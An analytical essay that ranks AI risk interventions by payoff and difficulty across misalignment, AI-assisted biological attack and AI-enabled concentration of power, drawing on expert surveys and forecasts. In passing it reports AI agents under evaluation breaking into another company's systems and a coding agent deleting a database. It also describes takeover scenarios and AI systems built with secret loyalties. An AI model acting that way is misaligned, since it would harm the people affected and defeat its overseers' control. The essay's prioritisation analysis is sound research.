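# Ranking AI safety interventions by payoff and difficulty: misalignment, biological attack and concentration of power

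## Why the largest risk may not offer the best intervention

An intervention is a specific action that a specific actor takes to lower a risk. Interventions against the dangers of artificial intelligence include research into training AI systems to do what their developers intend, tests for dangerous abilities, disclosure laws, and stockpiles of protective masks for an engineered pandemic. Nobody can fund, carry out or legislate more than a few of these. Prioritisation means choosing those few by comparing the harm each would prevent with the effort it takes.

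The scarce resource depends on who is choosing. For a funder, it is money. Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations to find where the next dollar or full-time worker would lower risk most. A researcher has only one career to commit. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, roughly the staff of a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy. An official has limited influence and usually has to use it before there is good evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, calls this an "evidence dilemma", because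 policies based on thin evidence may turn out useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

### Three threat models

A threat model describes how AI development could lead to a specific catastrophe, including the actors and steps involved. Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* names loss of control, concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the most pressing AI risks. Different actors would cause the harm in each case, so different interventions might prevent it.

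Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The system itself causes the harm, and no person has to intend it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: the system has a goal that nobody intended, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings do not prevent it from doing so. The Panel, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, found all three in an incident in summer 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident ended, but the catastrophe would be a loss of control that did not end. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*,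 outlines a sudden version in which a superintelligent AI builds weapons and humanity dies out. He also notes that people who argue for this danger seldom spell out the physical steps and instead argue that disaster is the default once such a system exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but it relies on the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition came out before the summer's incident. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control either, but it does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

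In an AI-assisted biological attack, a person or group intends the harm and uses an AI system as a tool. In the route Chin describes, a developer releases a model with biological skills, a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and many people fall ill and die. Specialists call the model's contribution "uplift", meaning that it makes steps on an already known path easier or makes them possible for people without the training. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others, and investigators concluded that the sender had both sophisticated laboratory equipment and expert skill. AI could reduce the need for such skill. How far chatbots do so on their own is disputed. Chin cites one assessment that found no support for a significant increase in risk and another that found significant guidance for motivated attackers,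 and he thinks the case is clearer where attackers combine chatbots with specialised biological software. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The worst outcome is a pandemic from a virus that spreads faster and kills more often than natural ones, and Todd thinks such a virus could be designed.

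A small group of people could use AI to gain control that others can no longer check, without any rogue system or terrorist being involved. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to do this. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers who might refuse an order, and Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. They could build AI systems with a secret loyalty to a particular person or group, which each generation would train into the next until it reached the military. Or they could keep for themselves AI with superhuman abilities in strategy, weapons design and hacking. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds slower routes: a company or country might grow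 rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and citizens who rely on biased AI advisers might not notice in time to object. A handful of people would then make all the important decisions, perhaps permanently, since strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. Forethought's three mechanisms all require AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper was published.

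These routes overlap. In Chin's takeover scenario, the AI system's weapons include biological ones, and Forethought considers a case in which a coup leader's AI systems turn out to be misaligned and later seize power for themselves. Anyone adding up the risks has to count each catastrophe only once. A workable rule is to classify it by who chose to cause the harm. Releasing a pathogen counts as misalignment if an AI system does it on its own initiative, and as biological attack if a cult does it.

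The definition of loss of control matters just as much. The Panel defines it as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which would include an episode lasting a few days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still give very different probabilities if they use different definitions.

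### Three rankings

Someone who says that misalignment "comes first" may mean any of three things.

People who call a risk the top priority may mean that it is the largest. A ranking of risks by size orders catastrophes by how likely and how bad they are, but doesn't cover what anyone could do about them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts produced roughly this kind of ranking.

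Someone asking for the best intervention may mean the best one for a single risk, such as misalignment. For biological attack, the equivalent question is whether to work upstream, by limiting what biological software can do, or downstream, by making an outbreak less likely to spread. Chin's outlines help with this comparison because they show where a measure could interrupt each route. For a sudden loss of control, he places the measures mainly upstream, before anyone has built the system. A specialist who has already chosen a field needs this ranking and may not need any other.

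Or they may mean that the best available intervention against any risk is one against misalignment. That claim depends on a ranking of interventions across all risks, which would compare a wastewater monitoring programme with an audit for secret loyalties and a method for detecting deception in AI systems. A funder who can support work on any risk needs this ranking, but it is the hardest to produce and few people attempt it. Todd comes close by looking for interventions that help, or at least do no harm, from many points of view, and then for the most neglected of these relative to their upside, but he does not quantify the result.

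80,000 Hours rates whole problems by their scale, how few people work on them, and how solvable they seem. An AI takeover ranks first on its list. But these ratings don't compare interventions, and a highly rated problem can have many poor ones.

The best intervention against the largest risk is not necessarily the best intervention overall. Donors commonly make the mistake of picking the largest risk and then comparing only the interventions against it, when a smaller risk may offer a better one.

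### Payoff, difficulty and leverage

The payoff of an intervention is the harm it would prevent if it worked and the relevant actors adopted it. Payoff depends on the size of the risk, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be, and on the removable share, which is the fraction of that risk the intervention would eliminate if it were successful and adopted.

Estimates of the removable share can differ widely even among people who recommend similar measures. Forethought believes that countermeasures could bring the risk of AI-enabled coups down to very low levels if work on them starts promptly, which amounts to a removable share close to one for the whole package. 80,000 Hours, with a list that overlaps heavily with Forethought's, finds it unclear how much of the problem would go away even if governments and companies implemented every item. (It is considering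 a broader risk, with economic routes to power as well as coups, and that may account for some of the gap.)

An intervention's difficulty includes both the obstacles to its success and the resources it requires. An audit for secret loyalties might fail technically by missing the loyalty. The company might never agree to the audit, or might agree and then abolish it once it became inconvenient. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections on the way to seizing power. Together, these three obstacles determine the chance of success. If the audit has a 50% chance of working, a 40% chance of adoption given that it works, and a 50% chance of surviving after that, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. The resources it requires are counted separately, in either money or working time, as long as every intervention on the list uses the same unit.

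Leverage is the expected harm prevented per unit of money or work:

> leverage = size of risk × removable share × chance of success ÷ cost

So payoff supplies the first two terms and difficulty the last two. If two interventions cost the same, one with a 2% chance of removing half of a risk is worth as much as one with a 50% chance of removing 2% of it, because each removes 1% of the risk on average. A funder who wants to be sure of achieving something will prefer the second. Qureshi advises against making that a rule, because insisting on a guaranteed result can mean passing over the best opportunities, though she also thinks that estimates of expected value need tempering with common sense.

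In a hypothetical example, two catastrophes would be equally bad, so the larger risk is the more probable one, and the best intervention against each costs $10 million. Risk A has a 10% probability. Its best intervention has a 10% chance of success and would remove a tenth of the risk if it succeeded. On average it removes 1% of the risk, which lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points. Risk B has a 2% probability. Its best intervention has a 50% chance of success and would remove a fifth of the risk if it succeeded. On average it removes 10% of the risk, which lowers the probability from 2% to 1.8%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

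Risk A is five times as large, and the money does twice as much good against Risk B.

The size of A still matters. Because A is five times as likely, B's intervention has to remove more than five times as large a fraction of its own risk to be the better choice. It removes ten times as large a fraction, so it is better by a factor of two. The two would be equal if B's intervention cost $20 million, if catastrophe A were twice as bad as catastrophe B, or if A's intervention removed 2% of its risk instead of 1%. The 1% figure is especially uncertain, because any estimate of it could easily be off by a percentage point.

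Nor does the example show that Risk B is the better field to work in. Suppose that each risk also has a second-best intervention, again at $10 million:

| Intervention | Probability of the catastrophe | Fraction removed, on average | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against B | 2% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Best against A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 |
| Second-best against A | 10% | 0.6% | 0.06 |
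| Second-best against B | 2% | 2% | 0.04 |

A donor with $10 million should fund the best intervention against Risk B. A donor with $30 million should fund that and both interventions against Risk A, but not the second intervention against B. A donor who took the first row to apply to Risk B as a whole would spend the second $10 million on the worst option on the list. The size of a risk is a fair guide on its own only when interventions remove roughly similar fractions of their risks. When those fractions vary more than the sizes do, they mostly determine the ranking.

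### Why the rankings diverge

Four factors make the ranking of interventions differ from the ranking of risks by size. First, the share of a risk that can be removed varies, and a very large risk may have no known remedy that removes more than a small part of it. Second, existing effort varies. Where many people work on a risk, they may already have made the easiest gains, whereas 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working against AI-driven concentration of power. Third, interventions can have spillovers, which are good or bad effects on risks other than their target, and the basic formula omits them. Fourth, the position of the person choosing affects both the resources an intervention needs and its chance of success. For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises most people only to keep concentration of power in mind, but tells the few who are well placed to work on it that it is probably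 their best option.

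## Putting the three risks on one scale

Comparing the risks by size requires estimating how likely each one is over the same period and how bad it would be. Anyone who overstates a risk tenfold also overstates the payoff of every intervention against it tenfold.

A risk estimate is meaningful only if its time period and outcome are defined. A "5% risk from AI" could refer to the next five years or the rest of the century, and to a costly cyberattack or the death of everyone. Once people agree on definitions, they can compare very different catastrophes. A 10% chance of an event that kills 10 million people and a 1% chance of one that kills 100 million both equal an expected one million deaths.

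### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from June 2026, is the broadest attempt to rate AI risks on a common scale. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds, and between rounds they see how the others answered and why. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

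MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, asked experts about 24 risks over five years, up to late 2030. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so different people rated different risks. Of these experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 in power centralisation. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The laboratory told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so any one of these was enough.

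Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm in each scenario.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigation | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall |
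|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |

The 17% for misalignment is the sum of the 8-point fall and the remaining 9%.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. The researchers note that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, but caution that small changes to the scale's wording could move some risks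 across the 10% line. The figures also can't be added together, because one disaster could make another more likely and the researchers did not ask about combinations.

Mitigation leaves the five risks in the table in roughly the same order, but it changes how they compare with risks outside the table. Environmental harm started at 17%, about level with misalignment, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article about the study. With mitigation, it is three points higher than misalignment and joint first overall.

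Ranking the categories by proportional fall gives a very different order from ranking them by size. Competitive dynamics has the lowest starting figure in the table but the largest proportional fall, at 58%, while power centralisation starts third and has the smallest, at 39%. Weapons, power centralisation and misalignment are the categories closest to the three threat models. Of these, misalignment starts lowest and falls by the largest proportion.

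None of these rankings is firm. The intervals overlap so widely that power centralisation could be the largest risk in the table or the smallest. Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. The mitigated figures are also whole numbers, so rounding alone could change a proportional fall by up to about three percentage points. This could make neighbouring risks swap places, although competitive dynamics would still fall the most.

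### Why the falls do not measure tractability

The researchers warn that their design cannot establish what share of a risk good policy could remove, so the larger proportional fall for misalignment does not show that it is easier to fix than concentration of power. They suggest that the larger risks may have fallen further because experts think those risks are easier to reduce, because work to reduce them is already under way, or because risks that start higher have more room to fall.

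Calculating proportional falls deals with only part of this problem. If an expert lowered every risk estimate by a third, the larger estimates would fall by more points, but the proportional falls would all be the same. The calculation therefore corrects for the simplest effect of a higher starting estimate, but it cannot show whether the remaining differences come from tractability.

The scenario is also vague. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigation short because they worried that a specific budget or policy would anchor the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined better testing by companies while another imagined an international treaty. One participant wondered how much the reductions reflected a habit of picking round numbers such as 5 or 10 points.

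Most importantly, the researchers did not ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk was. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents some of the experts' comments as views on tractability, though. In one, an expert describes power centralisation as stubborn because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. That is a reason to expect the risk to be hard to reduce, but it doesn't show how much of it any particular law or audit would remove.

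### Where the categories differ from the threat models

The study's categories are also broader than the three threat models, and the threshold for catastrophe is lower than many readers would assume.

The weapons category covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so biological attack can account for only part of the 21%, and perhaps a small part. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cause far more than $20 billion of damage a year, enough to pass the $100 billion threshold over five years. On that reading, the total damage from ordinary crimes can count as a catastrophe even if no single attack is a disaster.

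Power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. One expert supported a high rating by pointing out that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the S&P 500. Such market concentration is very different from a small group holding power that nobody can check. The severity scale is also inconsistent across political and financial harm. Losses of $100 billion count as catastrophic, but an authoritarian takeover counts only as severe, one level lower, unless it becomes permanent or democracy collapses worldwide.

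Misalignment is defined as AI systems acting against the goals of their designers or users, which is close to the threat model. But the harm need not involve a loss of control. One expert gave the example of a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database, and imagined the same thing happening to national air-passenger records. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller economic and social harms. If their failures cost more than $100 billion in total, they could count as a catastrophe even though people could still switch off every system.

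The other two categories in the table overlap with these. Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether a criminal or a misaligned AI system uses them. The researchers accept that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could belong under either this category or weapons. Competitive dynamics means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery, one of the researchers, describes it to Burnham as an "instrumental risk" that creates other risks. Adding it to misalignment would count some disasters twice.

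The study is therefore most useful as a loose upper estimate for each threat model over five years. It gives no good reason to think that biological attack is a larger risk than misalignment, because nobody knows how much of the weapons figure comes from biological weapons.

### Forecasts under stricter definitions

Forecasters who answer narrower questions give much lower probabilities. The latest are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The Institute ran the survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

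| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, the figure for 2030 is 1%, compared with about 17% to 21% for the three categories in the Delphi study closest to the threat models.

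Much of this gap comes from the definition. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and financial losses alone would not qualify. The Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups put the chance that such an event, if it occurred, would occur by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying these figures gives a rough probability of 16% to 18% by 2031, close to the Delphi estimates. The Delphi experts were still more pessimistic, because they gave similar probabilities to individual categories of risk, while the Institute's question covered AI-driven events of every kind.

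Another part of the gap arises because the Delphi figures are means and the Institute's are medians. A few very high answers can raise a mean a lot while hardly moving a median. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, more than three times as high.

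The estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the discussion began. The Delphi researchers concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

Careful discussion does not remove the disagreement. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics examined their differences in April and May 2023. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. That is a factor of more than 160, far larger than the differences between the three risks in the Delphi study. Someone who ranks the risks using one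 group's estimate for misalignment and the other's for biological attack will mostly be comparing the groups rather than the risks.

A fair comparison would use forecasts from the same people for all three threat models, with the same threshold and deadline. The Institute's 2026 forecasts don't allow this. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023, comes closest for two of the three. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.1% that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and 0.8% that engineered pathogens would. But the pathogen figure includes attacks that don't use AI, and both forecasts predate the latest AI systems.

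The question in the 2026 survey closest to concentration of power is about democracy. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today. This only partly captures the risk, because a country can become authoritarian through ordinary politics, and a small group could gain decisive power over AI while elections continued.

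Combining the forecasts for slow and rapid progress also requires a probability for each scenario. If rapid progress had a probability of 25% and slow progress 75%, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. The panel's view of the scenarios is hard to use for these probabilities because the question asked panellists to predict how the panel would answer. For the same reason, the Institute had to revise its account of that view in *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel.

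Both the Delphi study and the Institute's 2026 survey closed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so neither reflects that evidence about misalignment.

### How bad each outcome would be

The Delphi scale is little help in comparing how bad the risks are, because its top level includes both a million deaths and a threat to the existence of humanity. The researchers acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in (authoritarian rule that nobody can undo) might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, two risks with the same probability of catastrophe could differ a hundredfold in severity.

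Deaths are the easiest harm to compare. A pandemic that killed 80 million people would kill about 1% of humanity, and extinction would kill about 100 times as many. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Survivors of even a terrible pandemic could probably rebuild, so the difference between the two is much larger for anyone who cares about people not yet born.

A death count does not work for a permanent loss of control, because everyone could survive it. AI systems might then treat people well, neglect them or keep them in misery, and people could not change their situation. Rule by a few people could also begin without anyone dying. Some forecasts leave these outcomes out. The Institute's 2023 exercise with concerned experts and sceptics defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years,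 so a prosperous and permanent dictatorship would not have counted.

Misaligned AI and a small group of people could each gain permanent control, and it is not obvious which would be worse.

Human rule could be worse than rule by a misaligned AI, partly because anyone who overcomes every check on their authority is likely to be unusually ruthless. Human rulers may also want revenge or enjoy domination, which require living victims, whereas a misaligned AI might have no interest in people at all. Its developers will usually have tried to make it honest and considerate, and some of that training might survive even if it takes control. In the past, human tyranny has been limited because rulers die and armies change sides. A ruler with AI soldiers and officials could avoid such defections, and could leave behind AI systems that keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler dies. Life under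 such a regime could be worse than extinction.

The opposing argument is that even if most AI systems turn out to be considerate, a system that took control against people's wishes would probably be one whose training had failed in an important way. It might kill everyone because they could interfere with its plans. Human rulers usually want other people around and share some of their ideas about what makes life good, such as health, friendship and pleasure. In an economy run by advanced AI, a ruler could make everyone comfortable while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill could do a lot of good. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas rulers can change their minds or lose power to a rival.

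An AI takeover seems worse than a human seizure of power for people alive at the time, because it carries a greater risk of killing all of them. The long-term comparison is much less clear, because it depends on whether a misaligned AI system would create anything valuable, whether a human ruler would stay open to persuasion or make their current wishes permanent, and how many people ruled. Several hundred rulers would have to bargain with one another and might preserve a wider range of values than a single dictator would. Neither outcome has a historical precedent, so any number for their relative badness is a judgement, and anyone ranking the risks should state theirs openly.

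### Time horizon and future generations

The Delphi researchers chose a five-year horizon because experts could still base their answers on visible trends. They thought 10 or 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results more useful. For a funder, though, a short horizon leaves out most of the risk if the dangerous systems arrive later. In the Institute's survey, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is 10 times the probability by 2030 if progress is rapid, and 25 times if it is slow.

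A longer horizon also affects the three risks differently. A biological attacker might need only limited help from AI, whereas an AI takeover or a seizure of power through AI probably requires much more capable systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The definition is strict, requiring AI to outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who accepts that date will see little risk of a takeover before 2030, but anyone who expects such systems within three years will see much more and may find a five-year horizon long enough.

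The weight given to future generations similarly changes how bad each outcome is. If only people alive at the time count, a pandemic that kills one person in twenty is 5% as bad as extinction. If all future people count, it may be only a tiny fraction as bad as extinction, because later generations can recover. Permanent rule by AI or by a few people becomes worse by comparison, since it would affect every later generation.

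The hypothetical figures below show how much these choices matter. A loss of 100% means that everyone dies or that the future loses all its value. Each expected loss is the probability multiplied by the share lost.

| | AI takeover | Biological attack | Seizure of power by a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2030 | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Probability by 2100 | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Loss to people alive at the time | 50% | 5% | 10% |
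| Loss to future generations | 80% | 1% | 60% |
| Expected loss by 2030, people alive at the time | 0.025% | **0.05%** | 0.01% |
| Expected loss by 2100, people alive at the time | **2%** | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Expected loss by 2030, future generations | 0.04% | 0.01% | **0.06%** |
| Expected loss by 2100, future generations | 3.2% | 0.06% | **3.6%** |

Over the shorter period, biological attack is the largest risk to people alive at the time, because it is the most likely. Over the period to 2100, AI takeover is the largest risk to them. For future generations, a seizure of power is the largest risk over both periods. Two people who agree on every probability and loss in the table could therefore still disagree about which risk is largest, because they consider different periods or give different weight to future generations.

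Most people would give some weight to both the present and the future. With these figures and a deadline of 2100, a seizure of power ranks above AI takeover only if future generations get more than about 78% of the weight. With a deadline of 2030, it ranks above biological attack if they get more than about 44%.

The result also depends on how bad human rule is judged to be compared with AI rule. If the loss to future generations from a seizure of power were 50% instead of 60%, AI takeover would be the largest risk by 2100 at any weighting.

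## Estimating what an extra unit of effort achieves

The size of a risk limits how much harm anyone can prevent by working on it. The harm prevented by an extra dollar or year of work depends on how much people have already done and how hard the remaining work is.

A common method estimates what extra effort would achieve on a whole problem before looking at any single intervention. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good done by an extra dollar into scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one more dollar makes, so it is high when a problem receives little money. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky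 developed the idea around 2013 for the grantmaker that became Open Philanthropy, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed the quantitative version in late 2014.

The three factors multiply together:

> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar.

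Suppose a risk carries an expected one million deaths, so removing 1% of it prevents 10,000. Suppose also that a 1% increase in spending removes 0.072% of the risk. If the field spends $20 million, another $1 million is a 5% increase and prevents 10,000 × 0.072 × 5 = 3,600 expected deaths.

In the formula for leverage, scale corresponds to the size of the risk. Tractability times neglectedness gives the share of the risk that a typical extra dollar removes. For a single intervention, that share is the removable share times the chance of success, divided by the cost. Researchers can therefore use the framework to estimate what an average project in a field achieves before they look at specific projects.

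### The value of the next dollar

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that the multiplication is true by definition, whatever the relation between spending and progress. Predicting what more money will do requires an assumption about that relation. The usual one is logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If going from $20 million to $40 million solves 5% of it, going from $40 million to $80 million solves another 5%.

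Let R be the resources a field has and s the share that each doubling solves. The total share solved then grows as s × log₂R, which equals s × ln R ÷ ln 2. The slope of ln R is 1 ÷ R, so:

> share solved by one more dollar = s ÷ (R × ln 2)

The constant ln 2 is about 0.693. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical fields.

| | Crowded field | Neglected field |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (R) | $500 million | $20 million |
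| Share solved by each doubling (s) | 5% | 5% |
| Share solved by an extra $1 million | 0.014% | 0.36% |

The extra $1 million achieves 25 times as much in the neglected field, entirely because that field has less funding. It would achieve the same in both fields if the crowded problem were 25 times as large. Higher tractability alone could not make them equal, because doubling the crowded field's funding would have to solve 125% of its problem. But the neglected field would lose its advantage if doubling its funding solved only 0.2% of its problem.

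The spending to include in R depends on how long the result lasts. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* counts everything ever spent on developing a malaria vaccine, because researchers need to develop one only once. For malaria nets, which last two years, it counts only the spending within a two-year period. A method for detecting deception in AI systems is like the vaccine, and a stockpile of masks that expire is like the nets.

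People also help solve problems without meaning to. Most progress against ageing has probably come from general biomedical research rather than from the few institutes that study ageing. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of R and gives the problem a lower tractability, because doubling the deliberate effort less than doubles the total effort.

*ITN 201* (2025) warns against combining the scale of a broad problem with the neglectedness of a narrower one. For example, someone might use the whole risk of engineered pandemics as the scale but count only $20 million of spending on safeguards in AI systems, leaving out $480 million for vaccines, masks and monitoring. If s stays the same, an extra dollar would look 25 times as valuable as it is.

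### Reasons to expect logarithmic returns

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) describes a problem that stays unsolved until spending reaches an unknown threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall within each of ten doublings of spending, from $1 million to $2 million, $2 million to $4 million, and so on up to about $1 billion. At the outset, each doubling has a 10% chance of solving the problem, but the first costs $1 million and the last costs $512 million.

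Cotton-Barratt argues that a research field, which contains many problems, should show a similar pattern. He assumes that the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that harder ones are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first group, $100 million on the second and $1 billion on the third, for about the same benefit each time.

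Real researchers don't know exactly which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers two extremes: researchers who know everything and start with the problems that offer the most value for the effort, and researchers who know nothing and work on all the problems in parallel. Both get roughly logarithmic returns, although returns can fall more slowly for the second group. If returns were logarithmic, the value of extra work would halve as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In one model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, working on all of them at once reduced that value by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

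Some evidence also supports logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's *Scientific Progress* (1978), which observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only cause.

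The pattern is least reliable at the start and end of a field. An analysis by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which Cotton-Barratt cites, found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If returns follow the same square-root curve in both hypothetical fields, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ √R instead of 1 ÷ R, and the 25-fold gap shrinks to fivefold. Counting first-rate contributors is a poor measure of progress, so the analysis does not settle which curve a new field follows. But work on AI risk is young, and a few dozen people work against AI-driven concentration of power. 80,000 Hours thinks returns may even increase in fields of fewer than 100 people. In a field that small, another researcher may make the existing ones more productive.

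### How much tractability varies

If tractability were similar everywhere, a ranking could focus on scale and neglectedness. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that tractability varies less than people suppose. Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than that, and that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity much more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars, for example. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare among those that are large and neglected. Most problems therefore have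 between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved by one doubling. The examples that 80,000 Hours gave in 2017 cover the same range, with 1% where progress is slow and 10% to 100% where it is easy.

A hundredfold range in tractability is narrow compared with the differences in scale that Kwa had in mind. He cites estimates of existential risk of 0.1% from nuclear war over a century and about 30% from AI, a 300-fold difference. The three AI risks are much closer in probability. In the Delphi study, the categories nearest to them had probabilities of catastrophe between 17% and 21%, so even a twofold difference in tractability would outweigh the difference in probability. Kwa's argument is therefore a poor reason to ignore tractability when choosing among the three.

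It also has exceptions. Clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard has roughly constant returns, because each truckload costs about the same. Some problems may have no solution. Teleportation, for example, may be physically impossible. Other problems may have a solution that nobody knows how to look for, which is a serious possibility for misalignment. A reader of Kwa's post reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, saw no promising way to tackle the core of the problem at that time. If the Institute was right, each doubling of funding for existing approaches might solve far less than 1% of the problem.

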